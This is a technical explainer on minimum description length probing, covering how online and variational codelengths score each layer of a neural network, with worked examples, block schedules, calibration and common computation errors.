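# Minimum description length as a measure of representation quality across the layers of a neural network

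## Layers, probes and the length of a code

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which passes a vector of numbers to the next. Minimum description length (MDL) probing scores a layer by the number of bits needed to send a set of labels to someone who already has that layer's vectors. The labels record a property of the input that the researcher chooses, such as the part of speech of each word in a text. The count includes the bits needed to describe the rule that turns vectors into labels, so it is lower for a layer from which a simple rule recovers the labels than for one that needs a complicated rule.

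### Layers and probes

A layer's representation of an input, also called its features, is the vector that a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change) produces at that layer. The encoder is the part of the network from the input up to that point. A language model produces a vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 24 layers produces 24 different representations of the same token in the same sentence.

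A probe is a small classifier trained to predict labels from the features of one layer while the encoder stays fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes, which multiply the features by a matrix of weights, add a constant for each class and rescale the results into class probabilities. They fitted a probe to the output of each of sixteen blocks in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probes' error rate on validation images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with one slight increase along the way.

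That improvement cannot come from new information, because each block works only on the previous block's output. By the data processing inequality, such a step can keep or lose information about the label but never add any. The later layers contain no more information about the subject of the photograph than the pixels do, but they represent it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the raw hexadecimal code of the same image, from which nobody could quickly recognize the animal. A score for layers should therefore measure how easily a classifier can recover a property, as well as whether the property is present.

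Researchers want such a score because they have to pick a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the field's most widely used tools, both for finding the layer that holds a piece of information and for detecting latent behaviours. Intermediate layers often work better than the last one, but the best layer depends on the model and the property, as Dimofte, Bau and colleagues point out in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026). Researchers therefore either guess a middle layer or train a probe on every layer. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a language model that steered an agent through a grid of walls, using them to predict the next move. Accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, and layer 17, the best, beat layer 15 by less than two percentage points. A sweep like this finds the right range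 of layers but gives little basis for choosing among them.

A probe's score never depends on the layer alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats every such score, including codelength, as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probe's labelled data. The codelengths of two layers are comparable only if the labels and the procedure for building and training the probe are the same for both.

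### What one label costs

Codelength comes from an imagined transmission, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes using two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the features x₁ … xₙ of n examples and their labels y₁ … yₙ, while Bob has only the features. Alice wants to send Bob the labels, exactly and in order, in as few bits as possible. Nobody writes the actual message, because only its length matters.

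Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a probe, which assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible label. Alice can then use short codewords for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. Short codewords are in limited supply, because Bob has to know where each one ends, and so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Once Alice uses the codeword 0, she can use no other string that starts with 0, which rules out half of all strings. A codeword of two bits takes up a quarter of them, and a codeword of ℓ bits takes up a share of 2⁻ˡ. The shares can add up to at most 1, just as probabilities do, and the average message is shortest when each label's share equals its probability. Setting 2⁻ˡ equal to p(y|x) gives the cost of a label in bits:

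ℓ = −log₂ p(y|x)

For four labels with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the ideal lengths. The first label takes 1 bit and each of the last two takes 3. If the probabilities are right, the average is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four codewords of equal length. Most probabilities don't give a whole number of bits. A label with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but no codeword is that short. Alice avoids this problem by encoding the whole sequence as one message, which is at most one bit longer than the ideal. Confident mistakes by the probe add many bits to the message. If the probe gave the true label a probability of 1/100, that label takes 6.6 bits.

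Over the whole dataset the costs add up to

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

This length is the cross-entropy loss summed over the examples, which classifiers are ordinarily trained to minimise. Training a probe is therefore the same task as shortening Alice's message. Most software reports the mean loss in natural logarithms, so converting it to a total in bits requires multiplying by n and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693. A mean loss of 0.10 over 10,000 labels comes to 1,443 bits.

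### The uniform codelength and the compression ratio

If Alice and Bob use no probe and treat all K classes as equally likely, each label takes log₂ K bits to encode, and a dataset of n labels takes n log₂ K bits. This total is the uniform codelength. For the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, it is about 199,000 bits.

The compression ratio is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength, and higher is better. Blier and Ollivier compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, including the model's description length, using the images themselves rather than a layer's features. That is a ratio of about 49, but they report the inverse, 0.02, so readers comparing papers need to check which ratio each one uses. The size of a kilobit also varies. Blier and Ollivier use 1,000 bits, while the ratios for part-of-speech labels in Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic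 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) are consistent only with 1,024.

Uneven class frequencies also inflate the compression ratio. With two classes split 90 to 10, the uniform code uses 1 bit per label, while a code based on the class frequencies alone uses an average of 0.47 bits. Its compression ratio is therefore above 2, even though it uses no information from the representation. Its average length per label is the entropy of the labels, H(y), which is a fairer baseline than the uniform code when the classes are uneven.

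### Why Alice must pay for the probe

Bob cannot have the probe in advance, because it is trained on the labels he lacks, so Alice has to convey the probe's rule to him as well. If the code length left out the bits this takes, the measure would be worthless, because large networks can memorise labels. Image classifiers reach 100% training accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, and a probe that did the same would have a cross-entropy near zero, as if random labels took almost no bits to send.

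The full codelength has a data part, the bits needed to encode the labels once the probe is known, and a model part, the bits needed to describe the probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the textbook form for data D and a model M: L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

For example, suppose Alice has 10,000 labels, evenly split between two classes, and a feature vector with 1,024 entries for each. She could send a rule that predicts the label from whether one particular entry is above or below zero. Naming the entry takes 10 bits, and specifying which direction means positive takes 1 more. The rule is right 95% of the time, and Alice and Bob agreed on that figure beforehand. Alternatively, she could send a table with the correct label for every example.

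| What Alice uses | Accuracy on these labels | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Codelength (bits) | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 50% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Memorised table | 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| One-entry rule | 95% | 11 | 2,864 | 2,875 | 3.5 |

The table has the best accuracy on these labels, but it doesn't shorten the code, because Alice has only moved the labels from one part of the message to the other. It would shorten the code if inputs repeated. If the 10,000 examples contained only 500 distinct inputs, each always with the same label, Alice could send a table of 500 entries and use 95% fewer bits without any rule for predicting labels from inputs. A codelength below the uniform one is therefore evidence of regularity, but that regularity may only be repetition.

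If every label is drawn independently at random, no code is likely to save much, as Blier and Ollivier prove by counting. Fewer than 2ᵐ messages are shorter than m bits, but there are Kⁿ possible sequences of labels, so only a tiny fraction of the sequences can have a message much shorter than n log₂ K bits. For any code and any network, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is at most 1 in 1,024.

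Encoding a real probe is harder than encoding a one-line rule. A million weights stored as 32-bit numbers take 32 million bits, nearly 200 times the uniform codelength of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training labels in ten classes. Two methods avoid sending this many bits. The variational code encodes each weight only to the precision it needs. With the online code, Alice sends no weights. Bob trains the probe himself on the labels he has already received, and its poor predictions early in the transmission add extra bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that these extra bits are, up to a correction term, an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, so the online codelength accounts for the model even though Alice never sends it.

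### The limit on savings

The features themselves set a limit on how far any code can go. Assume that the examples come from some fixed distribution, and write H(y|x) for the average uncertainty about a label that remains once the features are known. A short derivation by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, splits the expected cross-entropy per label into two terms:

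expected cost = H(y|x) + KL

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, and it is never negative. The expected cost per label therefore cannot fall below H(y|x), and the expected saving over the class-frequency code cannot exceed

H(y) − H(y|x) = I(y; x)

which is the mutual information between features and labels. If two classes are equally common and the features give away the label with 90% reliability, H(y) is 1 bit and H(y|x) is 0.47. No code can then save more than 0.53 bits per label on average, or about 5,300 bits on 10,000 labels.

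The bound applies to savings over H(y), not over log₂ K. Blier and Ollivier state it at one point for the uniform code, which is correct only when the classes are balanced. With the 90-to-10 split, Alice saves about half a bit per label over the uniform code even when the features carry no information about the labels. The bound also doesn't apply to a probe's loss on its own training labels. Memorising can push that loss below H(y|x), but the complete codelength includes the bits needed to encode the memorised labels, so on average it cannot fall below H(y|x) per label.

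Two layers with equal mutual information can have very different codelengths, because the codelength includes the model part as well as the data part. If the features are the whole output of a layer, and the next layer takes no other input, then by the data processing inequality the limit on savings cannot rise from one layer to the next. The codelength can still shrink with depth if a deeper layer permits a simpler rule. Voita and Titov likewise say that effective compression requires high mutual information, but that a good representation must also yield a simple probe. In a language model, the limit for a single token's vector can rise, because that vector also draws on the vectors of other tokens in the layer below. Voita and Titov say the lowest layer has long codes because its vectors ignore a word's context and so share less information with the labels than the vectors of later layers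 do.

### Where the measure comes from

The principle is much older than its use on layers. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing a model of a time series by the number of digits it takes to write the series down, which determines both the number of parameters and their values. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied the principle to neural networks. In their setup, a sender saw the inputs and the correct outputs, while a receiver saw only the inputs. They counted the weights as part of the description length to prevent overfitting. By 2018 networks had so many weights that the principle seemed unworkable for them, but Blier and Ollivier showed that the online code still compresses labels well. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating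 General Linguistic Intelligence*, then used that code to measure how quickly a pretrained language model learns a new task. Two versions of the model BERT reached F1 scores of 86.5 and 87.1 on a question-answering test, with codelengths of 102.4 and 31.7 kilobits. The second version had extra training on related datasets, and Yogatama and colleagues attributed much of its advantage to an output layer that could already predict the first block of answers. They continued to train the whole model, whereas Voita and Titov froze the network, a language model called ELMo, and computed the codelength of the labels from each of its layers with both the variational and the online code. Researchers still use the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an MDL probe with two layers, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding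 and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model of time series.

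## How to compute the online codelength of each layer

With the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. A researcher can compute a layer's codelength by training a series of probes on growing parts of the dataset and adding up each probe's loss on the next block, without encoding any labels.

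### The procedure

1. Freeze the network and switch off anything random in it, such as dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. Use labels that the network did not see in its own training, because it may have memorised those.
2. Run every example through the network once and store the vector from each layer.
3. Shuffle the examples once and keep that order for every layer.
4. Choose block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, again the same for every layer.
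5. Count the first t₁ labels at the uniform rate of log₂ K bits each.
6. Train a probe on the first t₁ examples. For each label from t₁ + 1 to t₂, add −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the true class.
7. Train a probe on the first t₂ examples, score the block after it in the same way, and continue until the last block.

As a formula, the online codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

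where pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ examples, s runs from 1 to S − 1, and i runs over the next block, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. Blier and Ollivier print this sum with s starting at 0, which would count the first block twice, but their algorithm correctly starts at 1. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, encode the first block with an untrained network instead of the uniform code. The cost of that block then depends slightly on the random starting weights.

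Voita and Titov put the first boundary at 0.1 percent of the dataset and double it five times, to 3.2 percent. The next boundary is at 6.25 percent, and four more doublings reach 100 percent. Their part-of-speech data has 950,028 training labels in 45 classes, so the first block holds 950 labels and takes about 5,200 bits to encode for every layer. Ten probes encode the rest, and the last one is trained on half of the labels and encodes the other half. Their smallest dataset has 6,851 labels in 19 classes. Its first block holds 7 labels, so at least 12 classes are missing from the first probe's training data, but the probe still needs an output for each of them.

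The code works only if Bob ends up with exactly the same probe as Alice, so they have to agree on the architecture, the training algorithm, the stopping rule and the random seed. Blier and Ollivier note that Alice can also send a few settings at the start using very few bits. For most of the practical choices below, a step is legitimate if Bob could repeat it with what he already has, or if Alice could tell him the result in a few bits.

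### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels in four classes, so that the uniform codelength is 2,000 bits. The boundaries are at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The losses below are in bits per label.

| Labels in the block | Examples the probe has trained on | Layer A, loss | Layer A, bits | Layer B, loss | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
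| 101–200 | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.50 | 300 | 0.55 | 330 |
| Total | | | 780 | | 720 |

Layer B has the shorter code, with a compression ratio of 2.8 against 2.6 for layer A. It gains its lead in the second and third blocks because its probe needs only 100 examples to reach 0.7 bits per label. Layer A already needs fewer bits than layer B on the last block, and with enough further labels its total could fall below layer B's.

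The first block makes up more than a quarter of both totals. Even with perfect features, the codelength here cannot fall below 200 bits, so the compression ratio cannot exceed 10. In general, the limit is n/t₁ when the first block uses the uniform code. With Voita and Titov's schedule, the limit is 1,000.

### The data part and the model part

To split the total codelength, a researcher trains one more probe on all 1,000 examples. The probe's summed loss on those same examples is the data part, and the rest of the codelength is the model part, also called the regret. If the training losses are 0.30 bits per label for layer A and 0.50 for layer B, the split is as follows:

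| | Codelength (bits) | Data part (bits) | Model part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 780 | 300 | 480 |
| Layer B | 720 | 500 | 220 |

A probe on layer A can fit the labels more closely, but it costs more than twice as much to learn.

The split between the data part and the model part is less reliable than the total. The final probe doesn't encode any labels, so training it for longer moves bits from the data part to the model part without changing the total. If the final probe on layer A memorised every label, its training loss would be zero and the model part would be the full 780 bits. The model part therefore includes memorised labels as well as any general rule.

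Marty and colleagues describe the model part as the area between the loss-data curve and its final level. They estimate it from losses on held-out data, so memorising cannot push the final loss towards zero. If the final probes in the example had held-out losses of 0.45 and 0.54 bits, the model parts would be 330 and 180 bits instead of 480 and 220. Two published model parts are comparable only if both calculations subtract the same kind of loss.

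### Block boundaries

Large blocks make the code longer because a probe trained at one boundary encodes every label up to the next boundary, without learning from the labels in between. Suppose a probe trained on m examples has an expected loss of c + a/m bits per label, where c is the loss it approaches as m grows. If Alice retrained after every label, encoding labels m + 1 to rm would take about a ln r bits more than it would at a loss of c per label. If she sends those labels as a single block, the excess is a(r − 1) bits.

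| Each boundary is the previous one times | Extra bits above the final level, compared with retraining after every label | Examples in all the training sets together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12% | 4n |
| 1.5 | 23% | 2n |
| 2 | 44% | n |
| 4 | 116% | n/3 |

If the loss falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m, doubling the boundaries adds 21% instead of 44%. Both percentages apply only to the bits above the final level, so the whole codelength grows by a smaller percentage.

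Coarse blocks inflate the codelength most for a layer whose probe is still improving with more data. Suppose the researcher in the example adds a boundary at 700, and the newly trained probes encode the last 300 labels at 0.40 bits per label for layer A and 0.54 for layer B. The totals become 750 and 717 bits, which cuts the gap from 60 bits to 33 without any change in the features or labels. Codelengths from different block schedules are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

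A large first block wastes bits because all its labels are sent with the uniform code, while a small one leaves the first probes with so few examples that they overfit. Blier and Ollivier started with 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and doubled from there. Their best network predicted worse than the uniform code until it had about 1,000 labels, and its total codelength so far didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. Alice can avoid most of this loss by keeping the uniform code for the first few blocks, which only requires telling Bob how many.

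### Training each probe

The standard method retrains each probe from random weights. Continuing from the previous probe's weights saves time, but a network trained first on part of the data often ends up predicting less well than one trained on all of it from the start. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, saw signs of this in image classifiers, most clearly on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The problem shouldn't affect linear probes. With a small penalty on large weights, their training loss has a single minimum, and both methods reach it if they run for long enough. For probes with hidden layers, retraining is safer.

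**Early stopping.** Voita and Titov halved the learning rate whenever an epoch (one pass through the training data) failed to lower the loss on a separate development set, and stopped after four such epochs in a row. That set had 40,117 labels, 42 times as many as the first probe trained on. Bob never receives those labels, so Alice would have to tell him when to halve the rate and when to stop. Naming one epoch out of 256 takes 8 bits, so the instructions for ten probes would add very little to a code of about 100,000 bits. In the worked example, however, three stopping times alone would take 24 bits, and the layers are only 60 bits apart. With so few labels, it is better to stop after a fixed number of epochs or to hold out some of the labels already sent.

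The stopping rule can change the codelength substantially. Blier and Ollivier also tried a code in which Alice checks the loss on the next block after each of up to ten epochs and tells Bob which epoch was best. This message adds less than 4 bits per block, but the new code shortened the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits with the same network.

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration affects codelength but not accuracy. Suppose a probe for two equally common classes is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, encoding a label takes 0.47 bits on average. If it always gives 0.999, each label it gets wrong takes 10 bits and the average is 1.00, no better than encoding the labels without a probe.

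Probes trained on small blocks are especially prone to overconfidence. For block-wise training, Bornschein and colleagues trained on 90% of the labels sent so far and used the other 10% to fit a temperature, a single number that scales the network's outputs before they become probabilities. Bob can repeat this step exactly. However, it leaves the probe fewer examples to learn from, and with only 100 labels, the temperature is fitted to only ten.

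Researchers often give rare classes more weight in the loss. Astrach and Pinter (2025) did so in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, when they measured how well a model of word forms represents features of speech sounds. Weights are acceptable during training, although they usually lengthen the code. For example, if two classes are split 90 to 10 and the features are uninformative, a probe trained with balanced weights predicts 50–50, which gives a longer code than predicting the class frequencies. The losses summed to get the codelength must be unweighted, because a weighted sum is no longer a number of bits.

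### Preparing the features

The same information can be easier or harder to learn depending on the scale of the features. Adam, the training algorithm that Voita and Titov used, changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever that scale is. If one layer's features are ten times larger than another's, each step moves a linear probe's outputs ten times as far, so a learning rate that suits one layer can fail on the other. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Both can be computed from the whole dataset, including blocks whose labels Alice has not sent yet, because Bob has all the features from the start.

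A label for a phrase or a sentence covers several tokens, so the researcher needs a rule for combining their vectors. Using only the last token's vector puts the lowest layers of a left-to-right model at a disadvantage, because in those layers it contains little information about the earlier words. Averaging uses every token but dilutes a property that a single word expresses. For labels on phrases, Voita and Titov let the probe learn how much weight to give each token. This makes pooling part of the probe, so the codelength also reflects how hard the weights are to learn. This method requires storing the vectors of all the tokens in each phrase, while averaging requires only one vector per example.

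**Layers of different width.** Most language models have the same width at every layer, but many image networks do not. The online code does not add a fixed number of bits per weight, so a wider layer has a longer codelength only if its extra entries slow down learning. Bornschein and colleagues show this with images that each combine a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit, where the label is always the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that received all three colours did about as well on held-out data as networks that received only red. The codelength with all three colours was about 430 bits longer, and most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 images.

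If the question is how easily a probe can use a layer as it is, the extra bits due to the layer's width belong in the result. To remove the effect of width, a researcher can reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. Bob can perform the same reduction, so it adds nothing to the codelength. However, it can discard a direction that varies little but predicts the label well.

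### Orders and seeds

The codelength depends on the order of the examples. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, measured this effect for the features of an image network on CIFAR-100. The codelength averaged 55,906 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) over five random orders, with a standard deviation of 134. The networks ranked just above and below it had codelengths of 50,969 and 60,549 nats, so the order was very unlikely to have changed the ranking.

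Two layers of the same network can be much closer than that, and many probing datasets are far smaller than the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. In the worked example, if the loss on a single label has a standard deviation of 1 bit, chance alone gives the total over 900 labels a standard deviation of about 30 bits, which is half the gap between the two layers. Using the same examples in the same order for both layers removes much of this noise from the difference, because hard examples tend to be hard for both. It is therefore better to report how much the difference varies across orders than to report the variation of each layer separately.

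The random seed matters too. Voita and Titov repeated their measurement with five seeds. Layer 1 of ELMo had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while the codelengths of the layers stayed well apart. Marty and colleagues averaged ten runs for training sets of up to 500 examples and three runs for larger ones, because small samples give noisier losses. Five orders, each with its own seed, are a reasonable start, but layers whose ranking changes between runs need more.

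Computing a codelength requires no test set, so the sequence can include all the labelled data. The whole sequence has to be shuffled, because parts of a dataset may differ from one another. Li and colleagues found differences between the training and test images of several standard datasets. On one of them, DMLab, reshuffling the two together raised the codelength of one network's features from 0.69 to 0.77 nats per label.

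Duplicate examples cause the opposite problem, since Bob may already have the label from an earlier copy. Astrach and Pinter tripled their set of speech-sound vectors by repeating existing examples (oversampling). If the copies were in the sequence they encoded, a probe could have predicted many of the labels by memorizing earlier copies. Duplicates should be removed before the shuffle. Words from the same sentence cause a milder version of the problem because their vectors share context. Shuffling whole sentences instead of single words reduces it.

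### Training on replayed examples

Bornschein and colleagues replaced the series of separate probes with one network that keeps learning. For each small batch of new examples, the network

1. predicts the labels, and its loss goes into the codelength;
2. adjusts its temperature by one step on that batch;
3. trains on the batch;
4. trains on several batches of earlier examples, which keeps it from forgetting them.

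The model predicts with a running average of its weights, which is steadier than the latest values. When the dataset is too large for memory, several pointers supply the earlier examples by reading through the stored sequence. At step t, each pointer jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which spreads the repeats evenly over everything seen so far. When the stored features of a single layer fit in memory, as they often do, the researcher can draw earlier examples at random.

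The comparison covered four image datasets and a wide range of compute budgets, with 100 to 250 random settings per method. Replay gave the shortest codes except on CIFAR-100 at the largest budgets. Retraining from scratch did better there, probably because a continually trained network never quite matches the performance of a newly trained one.

On CIFAR-10, the best replay result was 22,100 nats, compared with 31,400 for Blier and Ollivier's block-wise code. Most of that gain came from improvements other than replay. Without the temperature step, label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) and a rescaling of the network's filters, replay needed 32,400 nats. The rescaling alone saved 5,900 nats, and it applies to convolutional networks, not to small probes. All these tests trained whole networks on images, so replay's advantage may differ for a probe on frozen features.

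Li and colleagues used replay on frozen features because their method can switch between probes at any point in the sequence, so they needed a prediction for every label. Replay also gives a loss-data curve without steps. But it has many settings to tune. For each of eight probe architectures, Li and colleagues ran a grid of 576 combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the number of replayed batches, which makes 4,608 runs per network and dataset. For a linear probe and tens of thousands of labels, block-wise retraining is simpler and has fewer settings to tune.

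### Cost and software

In Voita and Titov's schedule, the online code's ten probes together take about as long to train as one ordinary probe with the same number of epochs, because their training sets add up to 100.05% of the dataset. The extra probe for the data part doubles that time. Replay takes about as much compute, since a network that repeats K earlier examples for each new one does as much work as in K + 1 epochs. Running the online code on 24 layers with five data orders each, including the extra probes, takes as much compute as training 240 ordinary probes.

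Marty and colleagues nevertheless call the amount of computation "extreme". They trained networks on raw pixels, with several runs at each dataset size and for many versions of the task. Frozen features avoid most of this computation, because the large network processes each example only once. Storing them takes 3.9 gigabytes of disk space per layer, for 950,028 vectors of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each. Stored features can't be reused if the inputs are randomly cropped or otherwise changed during training, because the features then differ from one pass to the next.

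Several groups have published code:

- *description-length-probing*, from Voita and Titov, extends two earlier sets of probing experiments and covers both the online and the variational code.
- *mdl*, a Python package under the MIT licence, is EleutherAI's *Minimum Description Length probing for neural network representations* (2023). Its developers were still changing it in October 2024.
- *complicity*, from Marty and colleagues, contains their block-wise estimates for image classifiers, written in PyTorch.
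- *probing-subphonemes*, from Astrach and Pinter, applies the online code to models of word forms.

Before relying on any of these programs, a researcher should check how it treats the first block, which data it uses for early stopping, and whether it reports bits or nats. A quick test is to replace the probes with the fixed losses of layer A above, for which the program should return 780 bits.

### Errors that show in the output

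Many mistakes leave a visible trace, so it helps to save the loss of every block as well as the total.

| What the output shows | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Codelength above uniform | Overconfident probes, a learning rate that doesn't suit the layer, or labels out of line with their features |
| Negative model part | A final probe that stopped too early, or a training loss that includes dropout, label smoothing or a weight penalty |
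| Infinite codelength | A probability rounded to zero, or a probe without an output for every class |
| Loss that rises from one block to the next | Unshuffled data or unstable training |
| Codelength below n times the final probe's held-out loss | Duplicate examples, or labels from the next block in the training set |
| Codelength too short by a factor of 0.69 | Nats reported as bits |

A codelength can be above uniform even when the program is correct. When Astrach and Pinter shuffled their labels at random, every compression ratio fell below 1, because probes that find patterns in noise make confident wrong predictions. The losses on individual blocks help identify the cause. If only the early blocks are above uniform, the first probes had too few examples, and a longer first block or better calibration will help. If every block stays close to uniform on a layer where other researchers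 have found the property, the labels may be off by one position, which happens easily when a model splits words into several tokens.

A negative model part means that the earlier probes had a lower total loss on labels they had not yet seen than the final probe had on its own training data. This should rarely happen if the data is shuffled and the probes are trained thoroughly. The first thing to check is whether the final training loss was computed in a separate pass after training, with dropout off and with the same logarithm base and number of labels as the online codelength. If it was and the model part is still negative, the final probe needs more training.

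## How to charge for the probe explicitly

With the online code, we can get the probe's code length only as the difference between two sums of losses. Alice can instead send the probe itself and then the labels, which gives the probe's code length directly. To do this, she needs to describe the weights in far fewer bits than a computer uses to store them.

### Sending the weights directly

In a two-part code, Alice first sends the weights θ of a trained probe and then the labels, encoded with that probe:

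L = L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ)

At 32 bits per weight, L(θ) is far too large even for a linear probe. A linear probe from 1,024 features to the 45 part-of-speech classes in Voita and Titov's data has 46,125 weights, including biases, which take 1.5 million bits. The online code sends the data's 950,028 labels, probe included, in about 100,000 bits. For a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the weights take 66 million bits.

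Compressing the weights shortens the code, but not enough to make it shorter than the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier collected published results for networks that other researchers had compressed to fit on small devices. The weights still took at least 400,000 bits for MNIST, twice the uniform codelength, and 14 million for CIFAR-10, 83 times the uniform codelength.

Alice could also round her weights. If she and Bob agree before training on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights, then a weight θ rounded to a multiple of ε takes −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. Halving ε adds 1 bit per weight. Coarse rounding saves bits on the probe but makes its predictions worse, so the labels take more bits to send. The best precision differs between weights, because some affect the predictions much more than others.

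### Why uncertain weights are cheap

The variational code finds a precision for each weight during training. It relies on Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument, which is easiest to understand with an example that uses a small set of rules.

Naming the one-entry rule takes 11 bits because there are 2,048 such rules. If eight of them make identical predictions because some features are copies of one another, Alice can send any of the eight. If she also has an unrelated message for Bob, she can use its next 3 bits to choose which rule to send. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can work out which eight rules were equally good and recover those 3 bits from her choice. The rule's net length is therefore 8 bits, since 3 of the 11 bits carried part of the other message.

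The same steps work for the weights of a neural probe:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the prior α and a training procedure with a fixed random seed.
2. Alice trains the probe. The result is a distribution β over weights instead of a single value for each weight.
3. She uses bits from an unrelated message to pick a set of weights θ from β.
4. She sends θ, encoded with the prior. For m weights at precision ε, this takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.
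5. She sends the labels, encoded with the probe that has weights θ.
6. Bob decodes the weights and the labels, repeats the training and obtains the same β. From β and θ he recovers the unrelated message, which is −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) bits long.

Subtracting the recovered bits from the cost of the weights leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)). The precision ε cancels, so Alice can make it as fine as she likes. Averaged over the weights she might pick, the whole codelength is

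L = KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ)

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The divergence KL(β‖α), which is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), is the model part. The expected cross-entropy is the data part.

A code can come close to this length without the unrelated message. In *Minimal Random Code Learning*, Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) let sender and receiver generate the same numbered list of random weight sets from the prior. The sender picks one, favouring sets that are likely under β, and sends only its number. A list of 2ᴷᴸ sets is long enough for the choice to be close to a draw from β, and a number on that list takes KL bits. The list doubles with every extra bit, so it would be too long to use for a whole probe at once, but measuring a layer requires only the length of the code.

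### One weight in numbers

Suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and training gives a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost of the weight in bits is

KL = log₂(s/σ) + (σ² + μ² − s²) / (2s² ln 2)

Let s and the best value of the weight both be 1. Assume that moving the weight a distance d from this value adds 50d² bits to the code length of the labels. The uncertainty in the weight then adds 50σ² bits on average.

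| σ | Cost of the weight (bits) | Extra cost of the labels (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.00 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.65 |
| 0.12 | 3.07 | 0.72 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 12.50 | 13.68 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 50.00 | 50.72 |

The sum is smallest at a standard deviation of about 0.12, where the weight accounts for 3 bits instead of 32. If Alice sends the weight at a precision of 2⁻²⁰, she uses 22.06 bits on average, and Bob recovers 18.99 of them. At a precision of 2⁻³⁰, both numbers are 10 bits higher, so the difference is still 3.07 bits.

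A weight that has no effect on the predictions takes no bits to encode, because β can stay equal to the prior. A weight that affects them takes more bits as the dataset grows. With four times as many labels, the same error adds 200d² bits, so the best σ is half as large and the weight takes one more bit to encode.

This growth of half a bit per doubling appears in a general formula. Under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all have a length of about nH(y|x) + (d/2) log₂ n bits for a model with d weights. For a probe with 2 million weights and 950,028 labels, the second term would be about 20 million bits, four times the uniform codelength. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions. The codelength therefore has to be computed rather than estimated from the number of weights.

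### Fitting the distribution

The codelength is the training loss. Each weight has two trainable numbers, a mean and a standard deviation. At every step, the program draws a set of weights, computes the loss on a batch and adjusts both numbers. Voita and Titov replaced the ordinary layers of their probe with layers of this kind and trained for 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate.

The loss and the divergence must be on the same scale. Most software averages the loss over the examples in a batch, while the divergence applies once to the whole dataset. The mean loss therefore has to be multiplied by the dataset size n, or the divergence divided by n. If a program adds the full divergence to a mean loss, the divergence counts n times too much, and training pushes all the weights back to the prior.

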